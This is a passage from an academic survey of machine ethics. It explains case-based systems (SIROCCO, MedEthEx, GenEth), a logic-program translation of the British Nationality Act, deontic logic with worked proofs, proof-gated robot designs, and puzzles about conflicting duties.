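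His alternative is an extensional definition, which explains a principle through its instances. When experts justify a decision, they often link a principle to specific facts of the case. Suppose a board finds that an engineer endangered the public by approving unchecked drawings. The program can store the link between the safety provision and the act of approving unchecked drawings. After enough decisions, the links stored for that provision together show how the board has understood it.

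To use SIROCCO, someone encodes a new case in the same formal terms as the stored cases. The program matches its facts against theirs and returns the code provisions and past decisions that may be relevant. McLaren tested whether the links helped by comparing SIROCCO with a version that ignored them. The full program predicted the relevant principles and cases better than both that version and a program that searched the full text of the cases, but it did worse than an ethics review board given the same task. The experiment supports McLaren's view that a principle's past applications contain usable information that its wording lacks, though it doesn't test whether the board applied the principle correctly.

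Encoding cases was laborious for both of McLaren's programs. *ProEthica* (Rauch and Weber, 2026), which builds on SIROCCO, gives much of that work to a language model. The model extracts nine kinds of items from a case, including roles, principles, obligations, actions and events, and a person reviews the results. In a board case about an engineer's use of AI, the first pass found 49 items describing the situation, such as the engineer's lack of competence with AI. The second found 74 norms and capabilities, including an obligation to verify AI-generated designs, and the third found ten actions and events. The reviewer edited several definitions and corrected one chain of causes. ProEthica then compared the case with 23 similar precedents.

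### Why Truth-Teller and SIROCCO give no verdicts

Truth-Teller lists points of comparison, and SIROCCO supplies material from which a person could answer the question and build an argument, but neither of McLaren's programs recommends an action. Besides his doubts about deduction, McLaren gives several reasons for this restraint in *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* (2011). People disagree about which ethical theory is best, and every theory needs simplifying assumptions and subjective interpretation before a program can use it. The beliefs behind people's ethical decisions also vary widely, are not fully understood, and are often tied to religion.

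These are good reasons not to expect a general-purpose moral judge, but they are weaker in a narrow area with few possible situations, where experts agree on many of the answers. The Andersons, a computer scientist and a philosopher, looked for such an area and tried to get a program to reach a verdict in it.

### How MedEthEx learns a rule

When a competent adult patient refuses a treatment that a doctor has recommended, the doctor must decide whether to accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes MedEthEx, a program that gives advice on this one dilemma. It uses three duties from medical ethics: nonmaleficence (preventing harm to the patient), beneficence (improving the patient's life) and respect for the patient's autonomy. These duties can conflict, as in Ross's theory. Ross left the weighing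 to intuition, but Anderson and colleagues complain that this lets people rationalise whatever they feel like doing.

Each action gets a score on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the greatest satisfaction. Suppose a patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs, and will probably die without it. Accepting his decision scores −2 on nonmaleficence, −2 on beneficence and +2 on autonomy. Trying again to change his mind scores +2 on nonmaleficence, +2 on beneficence and −1 on autonomy. The autonomy score is only −1 because the doctor would be questioning the patient's decision, not forcing treatment on him.

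The program learned from four such cases. The table lists the scores for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy, in that order. The last column shows the better action's scores minus the worse action's.

| Refusal | Accept | Try again | Agreed answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-saving antibiotic, for religious reasons | (−2, −2, 2) | (2, 2, −1) | Accept | (−4, −4, 3) |
| Medicine that would ease a virus's symptoms, because of a false rumour | (0, −1, 1) | (0, 1, −1) | Accept | (0, −2, 2) |
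| Chemotherapy that would add some months of life, by a patient who wrongly believes he has no cancer | (−1, −1, 1) | (1, 1, −1) | Try again | (2, 2, −2) |
| Safe surgery for a disfiguring growth, probably because of depression | (0, −2, 1) | (0, 2, −1) | Try again | (0, 4, −2) |

Reversing each pair of actions gives four negative examples, in which the first action is the wrong one. MedEthEx then uses inductive logic programming, a machine-learning technique that searches for logical rules covering all the positive examples and none of the negative ones.

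Let $\Delta_n$, $\Delta_b$ and $\Delta_a$ be the differences in nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy between a first action and a second. Leaving out conditions that always hold, the learned rule prefers the first action if at least one of these lines is true:

$$\begin{aligned}
&\text{(i)} && \Delta_a\ge 3\\
&\text{(ii)} && \Delta_n\ge -1\ \wedge\ \Delta_b\ge -3\ \wedge\ \Delta_a\ge -1\\
&\text{(iii)} && \Delta_n\ge 1\ \wedge\ \Delta_a\ge -2\\
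&\text{(iv)} && \Delta_b\ge 3\ \wedge\ \Delta_a\ge -2
\end{aligned}$$

For the antibiotic, accepting beats trying again by 3 on autonomy, so line (i) holds and the doctor should accept. If the same patient instead refuses because of a false rumour about the drug, accepting scores only +1 on autonomy, because the decision isn't fully his own. The differences in favour of accepting become (−4, −4, 2), which satisfy none of the lines. The differences in favour of trying again are (4, 4, −2), which satisfy (iii), so the doctor should try again. In words, the doctor should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and would lead to any harm or a severe loss of benefit.

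A simpler program would give each duty a fixed weight and add up the weighted differences. Anderson and colleagues reject this method as not expressive enough, and two of the four training cases show why. Call the weights $w_n$, $w_b$ and $w_a$. The antibiotic and chemotherapy cases require

$$3w_a>4(w_n+w_b)\qquad\text{and}\qquad w_n+w_b>w_a.$$

Together these give $3w_a>4w_a$, which is impossible if autonomy has a positive weight. No set of fixed weights can reproduce such a sharp change, because a fully informed refusal overrides even the prospect of death, while a modest harm overrides a slightly less autonomous refusal.

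After training on four cases, the rule gives the agreed answer in all 18 that the scales allow for this dilemma. But in twelve of the other fourteen, the answer already follows from the training cases by *a fortiori* reasoning like that of the result model. For example, if a patient may knowingly refuse a drug that would save his life, he may knowingly refuse one that would only spare him mild complications.

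In the remaining two cases, a refusal that is not fully autonomous would lead to harm but no loss of benefit. The answer in these cases does not follow from the examples, and the program has extended line (iii) to cover them. Anderson and colleagues call such extensions somewhat speculative, but would keep them until a counterexample appears. The extension seems right here, and it fits Ross's view that doing harm is worse than failing to help.

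Once it has a rule, MedEthEx works deductively. It asks the user questions about the patient, converts the answers into scores, and uses a theorem prover, software that searches for formal proofs, to test whether one action is preferable under the rule. It doesn't compare the new patient with the past cases that supplied the rule. A later system, EthEl, applies the same rule without going through a doctor, to decide when to remind a patient to take medication and when a refusal is serious enough to report to a supervisor.

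### GenEth and its test

MedEthEx's builders chose the three duties and the scales in advance. Anderson and Anderson (2014) present GenEth as a general tool, for which an ethicist supplies the duties and scales case by case. If the ethicist gives different answers for two cases with identical scores, the program detects the contradiction. The ethicist must then name a missing relevant feature or use a finer scale.

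GenEth has been applied to the question of when an automatic system should take control of a car from its driver. In the first case, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object, and the ethicist decides that the system should not intervene. The features are preventing a collision, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy. Leaving the driver alone scores the same as taking control on the first two features and 2 higher on autonomy, so the differences are (0, 0, 2). GenEth starts with a rule under which every action is preferable to every other. It then raises the rule's minimum difference for autonomy from −2 to −1, which excludes the reversed example, (0, 0, −2), where taking control would be preferable.

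In the second case the driver drifts in and out of the lane with nothing ahead. Now the system should take control, and the differences in favour of doing so are (0, 2, −2). The first rule gives the wrong answer, so GenEth tightens it and adds an alternative:

$$(\Delta_{\text{lane}}\ge -1\ \wedge\ \Delta_{\text{autonomy}}\ge -1)\ \vee\ \Delta_{\text{lane}}\ge 1.$$

Later cases add speed limits and imminent harm to people, as when a driver speeds to get a passenger to hospital. After six cases, the rule has five alternatives. When the system chooses an action, it can cite the alternative that justified the choice and the training cases that led to it.

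The rule fits its six cases but is unreliable outside them. An action is preferable under one of the rule's alternatives if it does better at staying in lane, and under another if it does better at preventing imminent harm. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a pedestrian, and the system could hold the car in the lane. Taking control is preferable under the first alternative and leaving the driver alone is preferable under the second, so the rule ranks each action above the other. This contradiction would remain until an ethicist entered such a case, which would force GenEth to revise the rule. Anderson and Anderson expect such revisions and concede that so few cases cannot cover everything an assisted-driving system might face.

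They tested GenEth's rules by giving five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions from four areas: medication reminders, refusals of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers, or 88 percent. All five agreed with it on 17 questions, and a majority did on the other 11. This was a fairly broad test for the field, since builders have tried most systems on only one or two simple problems, according to *A Use Case Library for Machine Ethics* (2026).

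The 88 percent figure makes the program look better than it should, though. One of the five ethicists worked on the project and agreed with the program every time; without those answers, agreement falls to 95 of 112, or 85 percent. About 60 percent of the questions came from the training cases. Agreement on those shows mainly that other ethicists share the judgements that went into the program, and is little evidence of how well the rule extends to new cases. The test also compared only the answers, not the justifications that Moor would want to examine.

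The most contested area was refusal of treatment, the dilemma MedEthEx covers. Anderson and colleagues had chosen medicine partly because ethicists agree more about medical ethics than about other branches of applied ethics.

### Does the program only pass on intuitions?

A rule learned from agreed cases depends on the judgements behind it. MedEthEx's answers came from a book by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's ethicist. If those people were reporting intuitions that happen to be common in their profession, the program has only put them into a neater form. In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson give three replies to a closely related worry, that ethicists may not really agree.

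The first is that most ethicists reject relativism, the view that moral dilemmas have no single correct answers. Relativists have to give up criticising societies whose majorities approve of terrible things, and they tend to overlook how much agreement exists. Anderson and Anderson mention that people now generally accept that slavery is wrong, although they once did not. This is a fair reply to relativism but a poor defence of learning from consensus. A program trained on the agreed cases of a slave-owning society would have learned that society's rule. The Andersons do want a framework that people can update, but the updates would have to come from people who had already changed their minds. (Whose agreement should count is a further question.)

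The Andersons' second answer is better, which is that scoring cases forces people who disagree to show where they differ. Two doctors who argue about a refusal may find that they see different features in the case, see the same features to different degrees, or weigh the duties differently. The learned rule can also reveal something that no single judgement did. The Andersons believe nobody had stated MedEthEx's rule before, although it was implicit in what ethicists already thought. People can then test the rule on further cases and revise either the rule or their intuitions. The Andersons take this back-and-forth method, called reflective equilibrium, from the philosopher John Rawls. It lets people use some intuitions to correct others, though a prejudice that runs through all of them would survive.

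The third answer is to keep machines out of areas where ethicists disagree. This isn't always the cautious choice because, as Tolmeijer and colleagues pointed out, holding a machine back can itself do harm. Keeping machines out would also restrict the Andersons' own work. Because the five ethicists disagreed about refusals of treatment, MedEthEx should probably remain an adviser, with a doctor making the decision.

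## How does a program deduce what is permitted?

MedEthEx had to learn its rule from cases because nobody had stated it before. Legislators write their rules down, so a programmer can translate a statute into logic and let a theorem prover apply it. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues did this in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (1986) for the 1981 Act that defines who is a British citizen. They chose the Act because it was controversial, fairly self-contained and, when they began in 1983, too new to have any case law. Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of its 73 pages in two months without expert legal help. The full translation has about 500 rules.

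### One clause and one query

Sergot and colleagues used Prolog, a programming language whose rules each have one conclusion and any number of conditions. Section 1(1) of the Act covers people born in the United Kingdom after the Act came into force. Such a person is a citizen if, at the time of the birth, either parent was a British citizen or was settled in the country. If $c$ is the date the Act came into force, 1 January 1983, the clause becomes roughly:

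$$\begin{aligned}
\text{AcquiresCitizenship}(x,d) \leftarrow{}& \text{BornInUK}(x)\wedge\text{BornOn}(x,d)\wedge d\ge c\\
&\wedge\ \text{Parent}(z,x)\wedge\text{Qualifies}(z,d)\\
\text{Qualifies}(z,d) \leftarrow{}& \text{BritishCitizen}(z,d)\\
\text{Qualifies}(z,d) \leftarrow{}& \text{SettledInUK}(z,d)
\end{aligned}$$

The arrow means "if", and Prolog works backwards along it. To establish a conclusion, it tries to establish the conditions, then the conditions of those conditions. When it has no rule or stored fact for a condition, it prompts the user for an answer.

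In a sample session, the user wants to know whether a boy called Peter was a British citizen on 16 January 1984. The proof goes as follows:

1. Peter was born in the United Kingdom on 3 May 1983, after the Act came into force. He therefore acquired citizenship at birth if he had a qualifying parent.
2. The user names William as Peter's father, so the program tries to show that William was a British citizen on 3 May 1983.
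3. Under section 11(1), people who were citizens of the United Kingdom and Colonies just before the Act came into force, and had the right to live in Britain, became British citizens on that day. The user confirms that William met both conditions.
4. William therefore qualifies, and Peter acquired citizenship at birth. The user confirms that Peter has not died, renounced his citizenship or lost it by official order.
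5. Peter was therefore a British citizen on 16 January 1984, under section 1(1).

The user can type "why" at any question to see which rule made it relevant, and "how" after the answer to see the proof. For example, when the program prompts for the name of Peter's father, typing "why" displays the rule about qualifying parents.

### What was hard about the Act

Vague terms caused less trouble than one might expect. The Act requires some applicants to be of good character but never defines the phrase, so the program assumes the condition holds and states this assumption in its answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character." This leaves the user to decide whether Peter is of good character, which is the hardest question.

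Negation caused a worse problem, because Prolog treats a statement as false if every attempt to prove it fails. That works well for most exceptions, since it is natural to assume that an exception doesn't apply if nobody can show that it does. But the Act treats a newborn baby found abandoned in the United Kingdom as born there to a qualifying parent unless someone shows otherwise. If nobody knows who the parents are, the program fails to find a qualifying parent, takes this as showing that there wasn't one, and denies the baby the citizenship that the Act is meant to grant. Sergot and colleagues avoided this by having the program ask the user directly whether each parent lacked the relevant status, and only after both parents had been identified.

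The same clause causes trouble for deduction in general. If the parents turn up later and neither of them qualified, the conclusion that the baby is a citizen must be withdrawn, but in ordinary logic a new fact never removes a conclusion that already follows. The Act had no provision for this situation, and its drafters seem to have missed the possibility. *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026) describes PROLEG, a later Prolog-based system that began as a model of Japanese legal reasoning and has exceptions and the burden of proof built in.

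Other clauses depend on what would have happened, for example whether a man would have become a citizen if he had not died first. Sergot and colleagues wrote separate rules for the living and the dead, which was tedious and made the program longer. Official discretion was easier to encode. For example, where a minister may extend a twelve-month limit to six years, a second rule applies if the minister decides to extend it.

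Much of the work was trial and error. The first rule written for section 1(1) concluded only that someone was a citizen. But section 1(3) turned out to apply to people who were not citizens under the two subsections before it, so the conclusion also had to record the subsection and the date. Section 47 lets a child become legitimate when the parents marry, and under the Act a man is the father only of his legitimate children. "Parent" therefore needed a date too, and every rule with a condition about parents had to change. Sergot and colleagues compare the process to choosing axioms in mathematics. People cannot justify axioms as rigorously as they can derive theorems from them.

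### The logic of obligation

The Nationality Act mostly defines a status, while ethical rules concern what people must, may and must not do. A program needs to represent how these three are related. In Victor's deduction earlier, a single predicate, $T$, stood for "must tell". With ordinary logic, a program can't infer from $T$ that Victor may tell, or that he must not stay silent. A programmer could add those inferences by hand for each action, but deontic logic supplies them for all actions.

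The best-known version is standard deontic logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) describes it as a tidied form of a system that the philosopher G. H. von Wright proposed in 1951. It adds one operator to ordinary propositional logic. $\mathsf{OB}\,p$ means that it is obligatory that $p$. Permission and prohibition follow by definition:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathsf{PE}\,p &:= \neg\mathsf{OB}\,\neg p && \text{($p$ is permissible: its opposite is not obligatory)}\\
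\mathsf{IM}\,p &:= \mathsf{OB}\,\neg p && \text{($p$ is forbidden: its opposite is obligatory)}
\end{aligned}$$

If neither $p$ nor its opposite is obligatory, $p$ is optional. Besides all the tautologies of propositional logic, there are two axioms and two rules of inference:

- **Distribution:** $\mathsf{OB}(p\rightarrow q)\rightarrow(\mathsf{OB}\,p\rightarrow\mathsf{OB}\,q)$. If it ought to be that $p$ brings $q$ with it, and $p$ ought to be, then so ought $q$.
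- **No conflicts:** $\mathsf{OB}\,p\rightarrow\neg\mathsf{OB}\,\neg p$. Nothing is obligatory if its opposite is.
- **Modus ponens:** from $p$ and $p\rightarrow q$, infer $q$.
- **Necessitation:** if logic alone proves $p$, then $\mathsf{OB}\,p$ is also a theorem.

Necessitation makes only theorems obligatory, such as "it will rain or it won't", not everything that happens. Logicians accept it mostly because it keeps the system simple. The system deliberately omits the axiom $\mathsf{OB}\,p\rightarrow p$, because people break their obligations.

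Logicians interpret the operators by imagining all the ways the world could be. Some of these possible worlds are acceptable by the standards of the actual one, meaning that everything obligatory here happens there. $p$ is obligatory if it is true in every acceptable world, permissible if it is true in at least one, and forbidden if it is true in none. Logicians also assume that there is always at least one acceptable world. This rules out conflicts, because if both $p$ and $\neg p$ were obligatory, both would have to be true in that world, which is impossible.

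Someone who thinks genuine moral dilemmas exist will reject that assumption, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes both axioms and the necessitation rule as contestable. The logic also produces paradoxes about what people should do once they have broken a duty.

### Victor's duty, line by line

Let $l$ mean that Victor is this client's lawyer, $n$ that the client reasonably needs to know about Victor's inexperience, and $t$ that Victor tells the client about it. The following proof shows that Victor is not permitted to keep quiet about it.

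| Line | Formula | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(l\wedge n)\rightarrow\mathsf{OB}\,t$ | The professional rule, applied to Victor |
| 2 | $l\wedge n$ | The facts |
| 3 | $\mathsf{OB}\,t$ | Lines 1 and 2, modus ponens |
| 4 | $t\rightarrow\neg\neg t$ | Tautology |
| 5 | $\mathsf{OB}(t\rightarrow\neg\neg t)$ | Line 4, necessitation |
| 6 | $\mathsf{OB}(t\rightarrow\neg\neg t)\rightarrow(\mathsf{OB}\,t\rightarrow\mathsf{OB}\,\neg\neg t)$ | Distribution |
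| 7 | $\mathsf{OB}\,t\rightarrow\mathsf{OB}\,\neg\neg t$ | Lines 5 and 6, modus ponens |
| 8 | $\mathsf{OB}\,\neg\neg t$ | Lines 3 and 7, modus ponens |
| 9 | $\mathsf{IM}\,\neg t$ | Line 8, definition of $\mathsf{IM}$ |

A machine has to go through lines 4 to 8, though nobody would in conversation. Line 3 and the no-conflicts axiom also give $\neg\mathsf{OB}\,\neg t$, which is $\mathsf{PE}\,t$, so Victor is allowed to tell. Necessitation applies to line 4 because it can be proved by logic alone, but not to line 2, since logic doesn't make it obligatory for Victor to be this client's lawyer.

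The proof does not settle whether the client needs to know about Victor's inexperience. Anyone who doubted this before will now doubt the second half of line 2.

### Robots that need a proof before they act

Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, propose to control robots with proofs of this kind. A robot may perform an action only if a prover can show that the action is permissible under a code that people have chosen. The design has four steps:

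1. People choose an ethical code $C$. Bringsjord and colleagues don't favour any theory, and would allow mixtures, such as utilitarian rules for doses of painkiller and duty-based rules for mercy killing. The code also needs specific rules for the workplace, for example a classification of medical procedures as obligatory, permissible or forbidden.
2. They translate the code into a set of formulas $\Phi_C$ in a deontic logic.
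3. They add background facts that have nothing to do with ethics. Some are general truths, $\Omega$, for instance about the order of moments in time. Others, $\Phi_D$, describe the robot's surroundings, such as the floor plan of the hospital.
4. Before any significant action $a$, the prover looks for a proof that $a$ is permissible:

$$\Phi_C\cup\Phi_D\cup\Omega\ \vdash\ \mathsf{PE}\,a.$$

The symbol $\vdash$ means that the formula on the right can be proved from those on the left. If the automatic methods can't find an answer, the robot stops, and people work it out with an interactive prover. Bringsjord and colleagues want proofs that resemble mathematicians' arguments, so that the people in charge can follow them. The robot must also perform its obligatory actions, except where available actions tie or conflict.

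Their main argument for the design is that a proof gives better grounds for trust than testing does. A robot that has behaved well in every test so far may still misbehave in the next situation, while a proof covers every situation that satisfies its premises, including untested ones.

Requiring a proof makes inaction the default. If the code doesn't classify some harmless action, the program can't prove that the action is permitted, and the robot has to wait for someone to step in. In an intensive care unit, the wait could hurt a patient.

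### Two robots and four codes

Intensive care is the setting of Bringsjord and colleagues' example. Robot R1 looks after a patient on life support who is expected to recover. Robot R2 looks after a patient in severe pain who needs a very expensive drug. R1 could switch off the life support without authorisation, to obtain organs for five people who will otherwise die. R2 could delay the drug to save the hospital money. People rank the four possible outcomes:

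| R1 | R2 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps life support on | Gives the drug on time | Best |
| Keeps life support on | Delays the drug | Bad |
| Ends life support | Gives the drug on time | Very bad |
| Ends life support | Delays the drug | Worst |

There are four candidate codes. J is a harsh utilitarian code for R1, and J\* extends it to R2. O is a common-sense code for R2, and O\* extends it to R1.

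| Code | R1's obligation | R2's obligation | Possible outcomes if the robots comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | End life support | None stated | Very bad or worst |
| J\* | End life support | Delay the drug | Worst |
| O | None stated | Don't delay the drug | Best or very bad |
| O\* | Don't end life support | Don't delay the drug | Best |

Standard deontic logic can express that something ought to happen, but not who ought to bring it about. Bringsjord and colleagues therefore use a logic by John Horty, who also devised the two models of precedential constraint. This logic has one operator for "this agent sees to it that $p$" and another for "this agent ought to see to it that $p$".

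For each code, the prover then tries to show that the best outcome will come about. It succeeds only with O\*. That code obliges R1 to leave the life support on and, because it includes O, obliges R2 to give the drug on time. If both robots comply, the first row of the outcome table applies. Under J and J\*, the best outcome cannot come about. Under O, R1 might well leave the life support on, but the code doesn't require it to, so there is no proof that it will.

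The proof relies on the robots doing what they are obliged to do, which Bringsjord and colleagues have to assume. They assume this only for what they call stringent obligations, where a robot is obliged to see to it that it is obliged to do something. But the codes state plain obligations, and Bringsjord and colleagues leave the step between the two to human overseers with an interactive prover.

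Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2015), in *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics*, redid the example in standard deontic logic. They used a general-purpose prover, Hyper, to check whether O\* could be in force while the best outcome failed to occur in some acceptable world. Hyper showed in about 2.6 seconds that this was impossible. The result needs no assumption about obedience, but it is weaker because it establishes only that the best outcome ought to happen, not that it will.

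Real codes would be harder to handle, and expressing their rules may be a bigger obstacle than the number of formulas. Bringsjord and colleagues expected a working system to need no more than about four million formulas, which they thought provers could already manage fast enough. But even Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law, that a robot may not harm a human being or allow one to come to harm through inaction, needs a more expressive logic than the hospital example.

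### What does a proof guarantee?

A correct proof guarantees that the verdict follows from the premises. If R1's overseers had adopted J instead of O\*, the same prover could have certified that R1 must switch off a recovering patient's life support. "Ethically correct" in Bringsjord and colleagues' title therefore means correct according to the chosen code.

In the hospital example, people first ranked the outcomes, and the prover then found the code that secured the one they ranked highest, so the example doesn't show that O\* is the right code, either. Such a check is still useful because code O looks decent enough on its own, and the check would reveal that it leaves R1 free to kill a patient.

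The example also leaves out most of the moral reasoning. J is supposed to be utilitarian, but its formula contains only the order to end life support. The five people waiting for organs don't appear in it, so somebody must have weighed their lives against the patient's before writing the code. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* concludes that deontic logics suit ethical systems made up of clear permissions and prohibitions, and do not suit those that judge actions by their consequences. (Formalising a whole theory, as some researchers have tried to do with Kant's, is a much larger task.)

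False facts are dangerous too. Suppose a code lets R1 withdraw life support from patients who have requested it, and a clerk enters a request in the wrong patient's record. R1 would validly deduce that it may withdraw life support from a patient who never asked for this.

People can agree on the text of a rule and still translate it into logic differently. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, had nine language models each turn ten provisions of European Union law into logical trees of conditions. They then used a solver to find every combination of facts on which two translations of a provision gave opposite answers. Translations with very similar structures still disagreed on many cases. The models split evenly on whether the AI Act prohibits a system that sorts people by race from biometric data for law enforcement, and legal commentators also disagree about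 this. A program could make valid deductions from any one of these translations, but its proof would not show that the point was in dispute.

Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, return to British nationality law forty years after Sergot and colleagues. In their company's system, language models write the rules from official texts and a solver applies them. The solver matched the written rules in all 225 test scenarios, as expected, since it only applies them. Simpson and colleagues say the system moves uncertainty from applying the rules to writing them, where people can inspect it, rather than removing it. The same seems true of Bringsjord and colleagues' robots.

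### Adding time, belief and intention

The hospital codes apply only to what robots do, but many people also care about what someone intended. According to the doctrine of double effect, an action with good and bad effects can be permissible if the good clearly outweighs the bad, and the agent neither intends the harm nor uses it as a means to the good. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) formalises this doctrine in the deontic cognitive event calculus, a richer logic that grew out of the earlier work.

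The calculus represents time by recording which events start or end which states of affairs, and when. It also has operators for what an agent knows, believes, desires and intends at a given moment. Obligation becomes relative to a situation, so $\mathbf{O}(a,t,\phi,\gamma)$ means that agent $a$ is obliged at time $t$, in situation $\phi$, to bring about $\gamma$.

Knowledge and belief need their own operators because ordinary logic can produce contradictions about them. Suppose a detective knows that the owner of the knife is the killer. Moe owns the knife, but the detective doesn't know that Moe is the killer. If knowledge were an ordinary predicate, a prover could substitute "Moe" for "the owner of the knife" and conclude that the detective does know that Moe is the killer, which contradicts the premise.

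Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested the calculus on two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill two people. In one version, the agent can switch it to another track, where it will kill one person. In the other, the agent can stop it by pushing someone in front of it. Either action kills one person and saves two. To check whether the harm is a means to the rescue, the program deletes every statement that mentions the victim and tests whether the rescue still works. Switching still saves the two people if nobody is on the second track, but the trolley doesn't stop if there is nobody to push. The program therefore permits switching and rejects pushing, as the doctrine implies it should. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord concede that this test for a means is far from perfect.

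The programmers specify that the agent ought to save the two people, and a rule of the calculus turns an obligation the agent believes it has into an intention, so the program doesn't discover the intention on its own. In *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us*, Bringsjord and Giancola (2019) use the same operators to define a fault they want to keep out of military robots, in which a robot acts on a desire that conflicts with its own belief about what it ought to do.

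Checking a machine's intentions also requires access to them. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord consider it impossible to verify that a black box, a system that reveals only its inputs and outputs, follows the doctrine of double effect. Its engineers could have it report its intentions, but they would then have to trust that the reports were true.

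## What happens when duties conflict or have already been broken?

Some duties arise only after someone has broken another duty. People who break a promise ought to apologise, and a company that has processed personal data unlawfully may have to erase it. Logicians call these contrary-to-duty obligations. Any program that deals with people needs to handle them, but in 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that ordinary deontic logic cannot properly represent even a simple example.

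### Chisholm's puzzle

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that he tells them he is coming if he goes.
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He doesn't go.

The four sentences seem consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others. Let $g$ mean that Jones goes and $t$ that he tells them. Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, give the usual translation into standard deontic logic, which makes up the first four lines of this proof:

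| Line | Formula | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\mathsf{OB}\,g$ | Sentence 1 |
| 2 | $\mathsf{OB}(g\rightarrow t)$ | Sentence 2 |
| 3 | $\neg g\rightarrow\mathsf{OB}\,\neg t$ | Sentence 3 |
| 4 | $\neg g$ | Sentence 4 |
| 5 | $\mathsf{OB}(g\rightarrow t)\rightarrow(\mathsf{OB}\,g\rightarrow\mathsf{OB}\,t)$ | Distribution |
| 6 | $\mathsf{OB}\,g\rightarrow\mathsf{OB}\,t$ | Lines 2 and 5, modus ponens |
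| 7 | $\mathsf{OB}\,t$ | Lines 1 and 6, modus ponens |
| 8 | $\mathsf{OB}\,\neg t$ | Lines 3 and 4, modus ponens |
| 9 | $\mathsf{OB}\,t\rightarrow\neg\mathsf{OB}\,\neg t$ | No conflicts |
| 10 | $\neg\mathsf{OB}\,\neg t$ | Lines 7 and 9, modus ponens |

Lines 8 and 10 contradict each other.

The most obvious possible cause of the contradiction is the translation, which applies the operator to the whole conditional in line 2 but only to the second half in line 3. Treating the two sentences alike removes the contradiction but makes one of them redundant. If sentence 2 becomes $g\rightarrow\mathsf{OB}\,t$, it follows from the fact that Jones stays at home, because in ordinary logic a conditional with a false first half is true. For the same reason, "if he goes, he ought to burn their house down" also follows.

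Suppose instead that we translate sentence 3 as $\mathsf{OB}(\neg g\rightarrow\neg t)$. Since $g\rightarrow(\neg g\rightarrow\neg t)$ is a tautology, $\mathsf{OB}\,g$ implies the new sentence 3 by necessitation and distribution. $\mathsf{OB}\,g$ implies $\mathsf{OB}(\neg g\rightarrow t)$ in the same way, so the new sentence gives no guidance about what Jones should do if he stays at home. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* counts this redundancy against both translations.

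The choice of translation matters outside Chisholm's example too. In *Deontic Logic for Human Reasoning*, Furbach and Schon (2014) prefer to put the operator on the second half of a conditional norm, because the other form easily makes a set of norms inconsistent. But their form loses some inferences. Suppose the norm is that a card with a vowel on one side ought to have an even number on the other. Given a card with an odd number, a prover can't derive that the other side ought to have no vowel, so Furbach and Schon have to add that as a second norm.

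Giving up the no-conflicts axiom doesn't help much either, because Jones still ought to tell his neighbours and ought not to tell them. The logic also combines separate duties into one. In the encyclopedia's version of the puzzle, which is about a promise to a friend, you therefore have a single duty to keep the promise and apologise for breaking it.

A related puzzle, Ross's paradox (after the Danish philosopher Alf Ross, not W. D. Ross), arises from a single duty. If you ought to mail a letter, standard deontic logic implies that you ought to mail it or burn it, since anyone who mails it does one or the other. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, find it counterintuitive to derive a duty that someone could fulfil by burning the letter.

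### Two duties that nobody could fulfil together

Jones could have met all his duties by going, but Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who apparently could not meet all of his. The student, whose brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, wanted to join the fight against the Germans, but his mother lived with him and he was her one consolation. Suppose he ought to join ($j$) and ought to stay with her ($s$).

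The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* points out that $\mathsf{OB}\,j$ and $\mathsf{OB}\,s$ don't contradict each other by themselves. Neither do $\mathsf{OB}\,j$ and $\mathsf{OB}\,\neg j$, because the negation of $\mathsf{OB}\,j$ is $\neg\mathsf{OB}\,j$. Deriving a contradiction requires two principles. The first is that anything an obligatory action unavoidably brings with it is also obligatory. Staying rules out joining, so $\mathsf{OB}\,s$ implies $\mathsf{OB}\,\neg j$. The second is the no-conflicts axiom, by which $\mathsf{OB}\,j$ implies $\neg\mathsf{OB}\,\neg j$.

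A second argument reaches a contradiction without that axiom. If the student ought to do each thing, he ought to do both, and if he ought to do both, he can do both, but he can't. Anyone who believes in genuine dilemmas has to reject at least one principle in each argument.

A theorem prover that derives a single contradiction can go on to prove any sentence. Suppose it has proved both $c$ and $\neg c$. From $c$ it can infer "$c$ or $q$", where $q$ is any sentence, and since $\neg c$ rules out $c$, $q$ follows. A robot that needs a proof of permission before it acts could then prove that any action is permitted.

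Without the no-conflicts axiom the trouble moves inside the operator. Wright (2018), in *Rightful Machines*, gives a four-line proof:

1. $\mathsf{OB}\,p$
2. $\mathsf{OB}\,\neg p$
3. $\mathsf{OB}(p\wedge\neg p)$, combining lines 1 and 2
4. $\mathsf{OB}\,q$, because a contradiction implies everything, and whatever an obligatory thing implies is obligatory

So one conflict would oblige the student to do everything, including betraying his country and his mother.

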